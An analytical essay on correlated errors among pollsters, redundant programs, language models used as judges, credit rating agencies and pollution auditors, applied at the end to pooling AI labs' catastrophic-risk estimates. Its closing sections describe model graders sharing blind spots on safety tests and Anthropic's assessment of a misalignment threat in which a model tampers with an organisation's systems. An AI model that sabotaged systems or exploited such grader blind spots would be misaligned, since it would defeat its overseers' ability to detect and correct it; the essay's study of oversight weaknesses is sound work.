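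The Democratic Strategist (2025) reported in *How Did Political Polls Do in 2025?* that polls underestimated Democrats in New Jersey and Virginia that year. Polls underestimated Democrats by more in the 2026 midterm elections. Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, found that Democrats beat their polling averages by an average of 3.5 points, compared with a typical miss of 2.8 points in either direction since 1998. Democrats did better than the polls in 18 of 22 Senate races.

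Morris, who runs a poll, blames the models that pollsters used to guess who would vote, especially those that relied most on whether people had voted before. In Morris's September and October polls, people who said they would definitely vote favoured Democrats by 15.2 points, close to the projected result of 14. So the samples contained some of the information, and pollsters lost it when they decided whom to count. This evidence can't rule out every kind of nonresponse. For example, Trump voters who had switched to the Democrats may have been less likely to take surveys.

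Rothschild (2026), in *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016*, asks whether pollsters' efforts to correct their earlier errors contributed to the midterm error. Nearly 70% of national polls in 2024 used some kind of political weighting. But Morris and Nir (2026), in *How the polls underestimated the Democrats*, defend weighting by past vote and blame guesses about turnout.

The size of the error varied between pollsters. Stevenson (2026), in *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, compared five pollsters' final polls in up to six close Senate races. The New York Times/Siena poll missed by 2.1 points on average, and Emerson by 7.2. Every miss of more than 5 points understated the Democrat. With errors like these, following the best pollster would be more accurate than averaging, but past accuracy can be a misleading guide to which pollster is best. Pasek and colleagues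 found that Republican-affiliated firms were slightly more accurate in 2024, probably because they tend to publish results that favour Republicans, which helps in a year when other polls overstate Democrats. In 2022, when the polls didn't overstate Democrats, those firms had no advantage.

### Shift the estimate or widen the uncertainty?

In the national figures above, subtracting past errors from the next polling average would have made forecasts less accurate. Correcting each average from 2004 to 2024 by the error of the previous presidential election would have raised the average miss from about 2.0 points to 2.8. Using the mean of all the errors since 2000 would have raised it to 2.9. Correcting the 2026 averages for the 2.7 points by which polls overstated Democrats in 2024 would have turned a miss of 3.5 points into one of about 6.

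Kennedy and colleagues wrote that the direction of the polls' error in any election is "tantamount to a coin flip". The polls have erred in the same direction in three presidential elections in a row, which is consistent with this, since chance alone would produce such a run a quarter of the time. The run could also reflect something particular to elections with Trump on the ballot. Pasek and colleagues say it is unclear which explanation is right.

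The size of the error is more predictable than its direction. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found no clear trend in its size from 1998 to 2014, even though response rates fell from 36% to 9%. They therefore recommend including the historical shared error in the margin of error. *Variance Deltas for Visualizing and Explaining Posterior Uncertainty* (2026) examines a forecasting model of the 2016 election that similarly accounts for shared error, using separate terms for several sources of polling bias.

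Allowing for the shared error doesn't change the estimate, but it can greatly change the forecast. Suppose an average of 12 polls gives a Senate candidate 52% of the two-party vote. Judging by the scatter among the polls alone, the candidate has a 99% chance of winning. With the shared error included, the chance is about 77%.

Shared error matters even more when an outcome depends on several results. If a candidate has a 77% chance in each of three states and the errors are independent, the chance of losing all three is about 1%. If the three states have the same error, it is 23%. In 2016, Hillary Clinton led narrowly in the polls in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin and lost all three. Forecasters had put her chance of becoming president between 71% and over 99%, presumably in part because they assumed different degrees of correlation between the states' errors.

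### From pollsters to labs

Pollsters gain from being right, and the public can see when they are wrong. News outlets rank them after elections, and *So, how did the polls do in 2024?* describes updating a set of pollster ratings with that year's results. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues say a lasting bias towards one party would have been surprising, because pollsters have strong reasons to notice and correct one. Labs don't have a comparable record or the same incentives. The polls are therefore good evidence about shared noise but poor evidence about shared optimism. Polling errors average out to zero over many elections, but that is no reason to expect labs' errors to do the same.

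The causes of shared error seem more likely to carry over from polls to AI labs' risk estimates. Labs miss dangerous behaviour that none of their tests bring out, just as pollsters miss the views of people who never answer.

Labs could widen their uncertainty as election forecasters do, although they would have to guess by how much. For a small risk, widening the uncertainty also raises the estimate. Suppose the labs' pooled estimate is 1%, and the shared error has a standard deviation of 0.7 in base-10 log-odds, a factor of five in the odds either way. Averaged over the possible errors, the chance of disaster is about 3%, because the true risk could be many percentage points above the estimate but at most one point below it. This holds even if the labs are as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic, and if they tend to be too optimistic, 3% is still too low.

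Pooled estimates could also be more useful for tracking changes in risk than for judging its level. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues note that a constant bias cancels when you look only at whether a candidate's support is rising or falling. If the labs always reported a fifth of the true odds, a rise in their pooled estimate from 0.2% to 0.6% would show that the odds had tripled. But this requires the labs' optimism to stay the same from one step to the next, and it might well grow with the amount of money at stake.

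## Programs and language models that fail on the same questions

Pollsters might be expected to share errors because they question the same public, but people can make the same mistakes even when they share only the task. Engineers learned this when they tried to make software more reliable through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs every version, and the majority's output is used. If each of three versions fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, at least two will fail on the same input only about three times in a million.

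### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether the failures are independent. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

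The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. But they failed together far more often than independent programs would:

| Versions failing on the same input | Inputs observed | Inputs expected under independence |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly two | 551 | 126 |
| Three or more | 704 | 0.5 |

(The expected numbers follow from how often each version failed on its own.)

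On two of the inputs, eight versions failed at once.

Voting would still have removed about 95% of the failures. The average version failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while a majority of three randomly chosen versions would have failed on about 37. If the versions had failed independently, that majority would have failed on about one, so someone who assumed independence would expect less than a thirtieth of the real number of failures. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, a 2026 paper that studies the same question in programs written by AI, cites later work by Hatton showing that such systems can be worthwhile even without independence.

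About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can give wrong answers when a computer rounds. More than one student handled only one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. Neither mistake came from the specification. Programs from different universities shared failures, and the student with the most experience in this type of programming made several of the same mistakes as others.

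### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the experiment tested casual classroom programming and not their method. They said that the program was too small to allow much diversity and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. They also cited a later UCLA experiment with six versions, in which the programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair of those faults was identical.

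In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment that had published failure rates. They also argued that counting identical faults is the wrong test, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They found no evidence that the UCLA researchers had tested whether failures were independent. In a NASA experiment, 20 versions produced by methods close to UCLA's were tested for this, and a group that included one of the critics concluded that their failures weren't independent either.

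The objection about students has some merit, but it applies to the UCLA experiments too. Professionals might make fewer mistakes, but it isn't obvious that those mistakes would be less alike. Knight and Leveson suggested that students' errors may well be more random. They claimed only that independence failed for this particular program, not that N-version programming was useless.

### Why teams that never meet fail together

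In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), Eckhardt and Lee showed that failures correlate whenever some inputs are harder than others. Suppose a test consists of one question, which is equally likely to be easy or hard. Every team gets the easy question right, but 40% of teams get the hard one wrong, so a team fails 20% of the time on average. If two teams' failures were independent, both would fail 4% of the time. In fact, both fail 16% of the time on the hard question and never on the easy one, which makes 8% overall. If one team has failed, the question must have been the hard one, so the chance that the other team has failed rises from 20% to 40%.

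More generally, let θ be the share of teams that fail on a given question. Two randomly chosen teams both fail on it with probability θ². Averaged over all questions, the chance of a joint failure is

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the risk there would be if failures were independent, and the second is the extra risk from uneven difficulty. In the example, each is 4%. Converting the variance into an error correlation, as for the juries, gives 0.25. The correlation is zero only if every question is equally hard.

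Low failure rates therefore don't imply independence. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, while the hardest inputs cause 10% of programs to fail. The average program fails on two in 10,000 inputs. Bringing the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion would take 17 versions, compared with five if the versions failed independently. If more than half of all programs fail on some inputs, adding versions makes the majority more likely to fail on those inputs, just as adding jurors makes a wrong verdict more likely when the evidence is misleading.

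Which questions are hard can depend on the method, so using different methods can reduce shared failures. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods. Suppose that 40% of teams using one method fail on the first question and none fail on the second, while the reverse is true for another method. Two teams using different methods would then never fail together, which is better than if their failures were independent. But it is hard to know that you have found two such methods. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli) argues that experiments can't establish independence for software that must almost never fail. The same presumably applies to labs' estimates of very rare disasters.

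### Language models that give the same wrong answer

Rival companies build language models separately, much as the students wrote their programs, although the companies train them on much of the same text. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, took multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong and counted how often the models chose the same wrong answer. They used results from two public leaderboards, one run by the company Hugging Face and one, called Helm, by Stanford University. They also estimated how much more often models agreed if they had certain features in common:

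| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Expected if models picked wrong answers at random | 13% | 33% |
| Effect of having the same developer | +7 points | +2 points |
| Effect of having the same base architecture | +8 points | Not measured |
| Effect of both being well above average in accuracy | +5 points | +14 points |

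(Well above average means one standard deviation above. Each effect holds the other measured features fixed.)

So using models from different companies makes shared errors only slightly less common, and using the best models makes them more common. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern when 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. The models' errors, measured against human ratings, had a correlation of about 0.65 between models from different companies.

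Random picking is a low standard of comparison, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If 70% of the models that err on a question choose one wrong option, 20% choose another and 10% a third, two models that err independently will still agree 54% of the time. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) allows for this by using other models' answers to estimate how tempting each option is. Some of the agreement that Kim and colleagues found may therefore come from the questions rather than from similarities between the models. This matters little for pooling, because a wrong answer that most models choose wins the vote whatever the reason they chose it. On the Colombian law questions, where a majority vote of 15 models did worse than the best single model, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* reports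 that when models erred, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy, since two good models agree often just by being right. It is

(observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. For example, two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would both be right 64% of the time and would give the same wrong answer 1.3% of the time, so their chance agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80% of the questions, their similarity is 0.42. A value of 0 means that they agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means that they always agree. (The full measure also uses the probability that each model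 assigns to each option.)

Goel and colleagues applied this measure to 130 models on two sets of difficult questions. They sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its band. Similarity rose with accuracy, but it was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they don't think difficulty explains the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and changing the architecture didn't seem to be enough to make models err differently. Their measure assumes that chance errors fall evenly across the wrong options, so tempting wrong options could account for some of the similarity.

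### Newer models as judges

Developers often have language models judge other models' answers, sometimes with several judges voting. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested such panels in 2026, including models much stronger than those in the 2025 studies. Each judge had to say which of two answers was better, on 400 pairs for which people had already settled the correct choice:

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority's accuracy |
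|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five weaker open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All six frontier models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three judges from rival companies were all wrong, or nearly all wrong, on the same pairs much more often than expected by chance, and their majority vote was only about one percentage point more accurate than a single judge. On 300 pairs from another dataset, made for safety training, their errors had a correlation of 0.60, and the majority was right 68% of the time, below the judges' average of 71%. Frontier models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from the same company. Controlling for how hard the weaker models found each pair barely changed the correlation on the first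 dataset.

Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the correlation. When the key is wrong, two judges that both choose the better answer appear to share an error. For judges that are 92% accurate, a key with 2% of its entries wrong would by itself produce a correlation of about 0.23. The researchers found that wrong labels had little effect on the correlation among weaker models, but those models make so many real errors that a few false ones hardly matter. The figure of 0.56 may therefore be somewhat too high.

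Other panels gave similar results. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and their majority vote was 8 to 22 percentage points less accurate than it would have been if they had voted independently. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimated that five models were worth 1.6 independent evaluations. But that figure, like the one for the forecasters at *Time*, is based on the correlation between answers, not between errors.

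However, strong models don't always err together. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of Claude and Gemini on 62 tasks, even though they were the two best models in the test. A group of other models had an average correlation of 0.90. A correlation measured on one kind of task may also not hold on another.

### What pooling models' answers achieves

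Pooling is good at reducing the random error in a single model's answers. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) found that averaging ten forecasts of the same event was substantially more accurate than using one, although most of the benefit came from the first few. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) describes an earlier study in which the median forecast of twelve models was about as accurate as a human crowd's.

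Fortuna and Bertalanič could separate this randomness from shared error because they had each of their 15 models answer every estimation question about 350 times. On any given question, one copy's deviation from the model's usual answer didn't help to predict another copy's deviation. But the usual answer was also wrong, by an amount that varied from question to question, and this accounted for about 91% of the variance in a typical model's errors. As in Eckhardt and Lee's result for program failures, the copies' errors were independent on each question but highly correlated across questions. Averaging 30 copies reduced the typical error by only 1.7%, whereas averaging 30 unbiased and independent answers would have reduced it by about three quarters.

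Teams of five different models with similar accuracy had errors 6.6% smaller than teams made up of copies of one model, but no mixture did significantly better than a team of copies of the best model. These models were fairly small, but a forecasting contest with stronger ones had a similar result. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), models predicted the success of new ventures, and a combination of all 20 did worse than the best one alone. Combining the best model with another strong one produced a small improvement that could have been due to chance. Picking the best model in advance requires a track record, however.

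Hogarth's point that different errors can matter more than accuracy applies to models as well as experts. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) found that Grok 4 ranked third in accuracy but was the hardest model to replace in a pool of forecasters, because its forecasts correlated weakly with the others'. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) found that when models sorted political texts into categories, some documents were hard for all the large language models, while RoBERTa, an older and much smaller kind of model, made different mistakes. Among the judges in the table above, adding five weak models to six strong ones doubled the effective number, though the three best judges alone were still more accurate than all eleven.

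Models can also share a bias without any incentive to do so. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 yes-or-no questions that already had answers. On average, they overestimated the probability of "yes" by 12, 7 and 14 percentage points, respectively. Spiro also reports an error correlation of 0.77, but this overstates how much the models' mistakes have in common, because the errors are measured against what happened and so include luck. If three forecasters all gave a fair coin a 50% chance of heads, their errors would be identical on every toss, although none of them had made a mistake.

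### When models grade the safety tests

Labs increasingly use models to run, grade and review their safety assessments, and Anthropic has had Claude review its own risk report. Because these models make correlated errors, the labs can too, even if they never share data. Suppose half of the variance in each lab's error comes from the model that grades its tests, and the other half is unrelated to the other labs' errors. If the grading errors have a correlation of 0.56, the labs' errors have a correlation of 0.28, and pooling five labs' estimates reduces error only as much as pooling 2.4 independent ones.

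This calculation applies to labs that grade the same test transcripts. If each lab has its own transcripts, the labs' graders won't make mistakes on the same ones, but they may still all miss the same kind of behaviour. For example, if 4% of transcripts contain something dangerous and every lab's grader misses half of these, each lab will report about 2%. Neither grading more transcripts nor pooling more labs would correct this.

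Shared errors may make a tested model look safer or more dangerous, depending on which model grades it. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too. The judges underrated more accurate models, whose correct answers they sometimes rejected. Goel and colleagues found that judges also favoured models that made similar mistakes to theirs, even after allowing for accuracy. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model 51%. These results come from exam questions, so they are only indirect evidence about safety tests, but they suggest that a lab can't make its grading independent just by borrowing a rival's model.

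People can measure a grader's errors by labelling some of the transcripts themselves. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each combination of judge and tested model against known answers. In the example above, people who read 1,000 transcripts that the models had passed would find about 20 dangerous ones, enough to show that the true rate was about twice the reported one. But they would have to recognise the behaviour that the models had missed, and Goel and colleagues expect models' mistakes to become harder to find as the models improve.

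## Credit raters and pollution auditors: optimism that follows the payment

Unlike pollsters and language models, credit rating agencies and pollution auditors may gain a good deal from the errors they share, because the companies they judge usually choose and pay them. In both trades the truth later came out, so researchers could estimate how much the payment had distorted the reports.

### How risky mortgages became safe bonds

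Before 2008, US banks bundled home loans into mortgage-backed securities and sold them in slices called tranches. Investors in the top tranche had first claim on the borrowers' payments, and those in the bottom tranche took the first losses. Rating agencies graded each tranche, from AAA for the safest down to junk. They gave AAA to between 80% and 95% of a typical deal backed by subprime loans, which went to borrowers with poor credit.

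The lower tranches were harder to sell, so banks pooled BBB tranches from many deals into new securities, called collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), and sliced those up as well. The agencies rated most of these slices AAA. According to *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's report, they did so because they accepted the banks' argument that if one security in the pool went bad, the next was very unlikely to go bad at the same time.

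A simplified example shows how much depended on this. Suppose a CDO holds 100 bonds, each with a 5% chance of defaulting and paying nothing. The AAA tranche loses money only if more than 20 default. If defaults are independent, the chance of that is about one in 50 million.

Now suppose house prices have a 10% chance of falling nationwide. Each bond has a 32% chance of default if they fall and a 2% chance if they don't. Each bond's overall chance of default is still 5%, and the correlation between any two defaults is only 0.17, the same as between the jurors with misleading evidence. But the AAA tranche loses money about one time in ten.

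House prices did fall nationwide, and borrowers in many regions defaulted together. The agencies cut their ratings of subprime and similar securities issued from 2005 onwards by an average of 3 to 10 notches, depending on the year of issue. AAA is eight notches above BBB. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. AAA was supposed to mean that default was extremely unlikely, though a downgraded security doesn't necessarily default.

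### Who paid and who chose

The bank that put a deal together also paid for its rating, and it could choose among three large agencies, Moody's, S&P and Fitch. Griffin and Tang (2009) describe the process in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* The sale of a CDO usually depended on getting particular ratings. The bank sent its plans to one or more agencies and could discuss the assumptions with them. If the bank and an agency couldn't agree, the bank could pay a small fee to break the contract and try another agency.

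Winning this business was lucrative. The three agencies' combined annual revenue rose from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, according to a subcommittee of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. Most of the increase came from rating complex products.

Even when rating agencies are unbiased, published ratings can be optimistic if the customer chooses which ones to publish. Suppose three agencies estimate a deal's risk with independent random errors of 0.5 in base-10 log-odds, and the bank publishes only the two lowest estimates. On average, those two understate the odds of default by a factor of 1.6. The unilateralist's curse applies here too, because the bank acts on whichever estimates suit it.

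The banks also had free access to the agencies' rating software. A bank could rearrange a deal until it just passed the model, so the deals that reached the market would tend to be those whose risks the model missed. This could happen even if everyone at the agency were honest.

### Why three ratings gave no more warning than one

Investors already had something close to a pool of estimates, since more than 80% of tranches in complex deals carried ratings from two or three agencies. Most CDOs had ratings from at least two agencies, and the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that the agencies' views "tended to be in sync".

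Requiring all three agencies to rate every deal, and then averaging their estimates, would have stopped banks from hiding the lowest rating. This might have helped a little, because some banks probably did shop for the best rating. Tranches rated only by S&P were later downgraded more often than tranches rated by Moody's or Fitch.

But the average would still have included any error that all three agencies made, whether they had ignored the chance of a nationwide fall in house prices or lowered their risk estimates to keep the customer. Investors who saw only the ratings couldn't have told either error from real safety.

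### The case for honest error

The agencies said they had made the same mistake as everyone else. Deven Sharma, S&P's president, told Congress in October 2008 that virtually no one had anticipated what was happening. He also said the US securities regulator had found no evidence that S&P had compromised its standards to please issuers. The regulator had examined over two million emails, and Griffin and Tang write that the evidence of mishandling was mostly limited to a few embarrassing ones. In the best known, an analyst worried that the firm's model missed half of a deal's risk, but added that it "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". A later official report included more emails, from employees at two agencies, about pressure from investment banks (Insurance Journal, 2011).

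The banks' behaviour is better evidence of honest error than the agencies' own testimony. Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS kept or bought large amounts of the supposedly safest CDO tranches, the insurer AIG guaranteed others, and all four lost heavily. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that these firms had believed their own models, which would be odd if everyone in the business had known the ratings were inflated. However, the staff who built the CDOs earned bonuses on deal volume, which gave them a reason not to question the models.

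Investors may have made the same mistake. Griffin and Tang cite Longstaff and Rajan's study of a company debt index, which found that prices from 2003 to 2005 implied losses of 35% only once in 763 years. Griffin and Tang use this figure to argue that a rare catastrophe is unlikely to explain the crisis. But the figure also fits the idea that investors, who gained nothing from flattering ratings, underestimated how often many borrowers default together. The index didn't cover mortgages, so it is only indirect evidence.

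### Ratings above the agency's own model

Comparing an agency's ratings with its own model's output can separate the effect of a shared method from that of a wish to win business. Griffin and Tang did this for 916 collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) issued between 1997 and 2007, using data from one of the three big agencies. They first checked the agency's model against a simple simulation of their own. The two gave similar figures for the share of each CDO that could be rated AAA, with a correlation of 0.82, so the model was fairly standard. The correlation between the model's AAA shares and those the agency granted was only 0.49.

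In 84% of deals, the agency rated a larger share AAA than its model allowed. On average, the agency's adjustment added 12.1 percentage points to the AAA share. In the fifth of deals where the model allowed the smallest AAA share, that share was 42.6%, and the agency granted 69.4%. In the fifth where the model allowed the largest, the agency added almost nothing, and the AAA share was 85.3%.

The adjustments look more like an agency helping each deal reach a size that would sell than like honest judgment about things the model left out, though the pattern can't prove what anyone intended. Griffin and Tang tested some of those things, such as the manager's experience, insurance and extra collateral, but these didn't explain the adjustments. Deals with larger adjustments also suffered more downgrades by July 2009, which shouldn't have happened if the adjustments were based on good private information.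 An analyst who simply distrusted extreme model results would presumably have lowered the highest AAA shares as well as raising the lowest.

The agency also departed from its published standard for the default risk of AAA tranches. Only 1.4% of the AAA-rated CDOs issued before April 2007 met that standard, and more than nine in ten met only the standard for AA. Around the start of April 2007, most new deals began to meet the AAA standard exactly. Griffin and Tang calculate that if the agency had followed its own model and standards, the AAA tranches would have been rated BBB on average. The difference in value was about $86 billion across the 916 deals.

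This calculation takes the agency's model as given, so any error in the model's assumptions about house prices and correlated defaults is additional. The study doesn't measure which of the two did more damage. They may also be hard to separate in principle, because an agency that profits from a lenient model has less reason to look for the model's flaws.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) summarises two other studies that hold more things constant. One, also by Griffin and Tang, compared two teams at one rating agency. The team that monitored CDOs after their sale judged them more accurately than the team that rated new business, and the gap between the teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. If the new-business team had followed the monitoring team's procedures, about a fifth of the CDOs would have had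 at least one AAA tranche that failed a key test.

In the other study, Strobl and Xia compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. Investors paid one agency, whose ratings served as an outside benchmark, and the rated companies paid the other. The gap between their ratings was wider where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. A common method can't easily explain why the gap would grow with the fees.

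Congress considered radical changes to the system in which issuers pay for their ratings, but left those changes out of the 2010 financial reform law, according to Insurance Journal.

### Auditors hired by the polluter

Duflo and colleagues tested the effect of changing who pays the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must submit an audit every year. Under a system that the state's High Court introduced in 1996, each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollutants in its air emissions and waste water.

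The system had formal safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, couldn't audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. But the regulator thought the audits too unreliable to use and reviewed most of them only as a formality. Factories paid about $480 on average for an audit, while doing one properly at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about $800. With fees that low, some auditors presumably didn't take all the measurements they reported.

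The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. For two years, 2009 and 2010, about half kept the old system and the rest, which Duflo and colleagues chose at random, had a new one with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
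- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, at the same places and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also made unannounced checks at factories under the old system, so Duflo and colleagues could compare the auditors' reports with repeat readings in both groups.

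### What happened to the false reports

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for soot and other airborne particles, but the repeated readings showed that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeated readings. If factories had been aiming just below the limit, the repeated readings would have clustered there too, so Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors had made up many of the figures.

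Across all the pollutants, the new system removed most of the bias:

| Auditors' reports compared with repeated readings | Factory chooses and pays | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Extra readings within the legal limit | 29 points | 5 points |
| Extra readings just below the limit | 27 points | 9 points |
| Average understatement of pollution | 0.30 | 0.09 |

(Points are percentage points, and the understatement is in standard deviations of the repeated readings.)

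More auditors per factory would not have done this. For particles, if every reading that auditors reported as too high really was too high, they passed about 88% of the factories that broke the limit. If five such auditors had independently judged each of those factories and the regulator had followed the majority, about 99% would have passed. Averaging the auditors' readings would have left the understatement unchanged.

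The same auditors reported differently under the new system, so the improvement didn't come from finding more honest ones. Some firms worked under both systems in the same year, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system. When Duflo and colleagues compared these firms' reports with the repeated readings, the firms understated pollution by about half as much under the new system, but the estimate is uncertain because the sample was smaller.

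The experiment tested the four parts together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on each other. An auditor with a higher fee but no checks could just keep the money, and one who faced checks but still needed factories to rehire him would gain from a reputation for leniency. The bonus seems to have had an effect of its own, because reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. But it began at the same time for all the factories in the new system, so something else might have caused part of the jump.

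### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, mainly because waste water was cleaner. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for some of this difference. When the researchers capped the highest readings, the difference fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

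The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Most of the reduction in pollution came from the worst polluters, which were the most likely to be punished if auditors reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Better estimates therefore changed factories' behavior only where the regulator was willing to act on them.

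Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated the new system's cost at $1,300 per factory and its benefit at $7,300. They knew of no other market for such audits in which the audited company didn't hire the auditor. They warned that the effects might fade after two years, for example if the people repeating the readings began to collude with the auditors.

Gujarat's regulator adopted much of the new system in 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that the reform required random assignment, and 3ie's *Improved Gujarat's third-party environmental audit norms* adds that auditors would get a preset fee and experts would recheck their work. In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that also call for random assignment. However, the rules leave fees to later guidelines, and auditors' duties still include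 audits that a project's owner assigns. If owners can also keep paying auditors directly, part of the old incentive could remain.

### Errors that somebody can check

Many of Gujarat's auditors were probably lying. Lying may be easier to stop than sincere over-optimism, because the auditor already knows the true figure or could easily measure it. Duflo and colleagues mention research by Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. Random assignment and central payment might weaken that involvement. A bonus for accuracy would do less for people who already believed their estimates were accurate.

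Paying the bonus also required a true figure to compare with the report. In Gujarat, an engineer could measure the same chimney or drain again. Investors can count defaults, but only after they have lost the money, and past defaults can mislead. CDO managers turned to mortgage securities partly because these seemed to have performed well, but that record came from years when house prices were rising. Investors could learn little from even a thousand deals from those years about how the securities would perform if prices fell nationwide.

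Nobody can check an estimated 1% risk of catastrophe by measuring it, but a regulator could still assign evaluators to AI labs at random and pay them from a central fund, because neither step requires knowing the true risk. Independent teams could also repeat the labs' safety tests, much as the engineering colleges repeated the pollution readings. But a lab could report every test result honestly and still infer too low a probability of catastrophe from those results, and repeating the tests would not reveal that error.

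## What the AI labs' risk reports have in common

Anthropic publishes long assessments of catastrophic risk, so outsiders can follow one lab's reasoning from test results to a verdict. Anthropic's *Risk Report: August 2026* covers the models that the company had on July 15, 2026, including Model 2, which it uses internally and doesn't plan to release. In it, Anthropic assesses three dangers:

- misalignment, in which a model with access to an organisation's systems tampers with them, or with the organisation's decisions, in a way that could lead to catastrophe
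- automated research, in which AI speeds up technology, including AI itself, faster than people can handle
- help with making chemical or biological weapons

### Verdicts in words

Anthropic rated all three risks "low", though it was less confident about automated research than before. It had previously rated misalignment "very low" but raised the rating because of recent cybersecurity incidents, Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

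A risk rating can stay the same while the risk grows, so recording only the rating can hide an increase. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the risk from the company's summer 2025 models as very low but "not fully negligible". Anthropic later called the risk from a stronger model, Mythos Preview, "very low, but higher than for previous models".

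The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the August report in a post also called *Anthropic Risk Report* and pointed out that no strict definition separates "very low", "low" and "medium". Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but chose "low" because it had become less certain. Mowshowitz read the same arguments and leaned towards "medium".

Ratings such as "low" and "medium" would be hard to pool. Two labs could both report "low" when one means a 1 in 100 chance and the other means 1 in 10,000, and a third could report "medium" and mean 1 in 1,000. A vote among the three would partly measure how they use these words.

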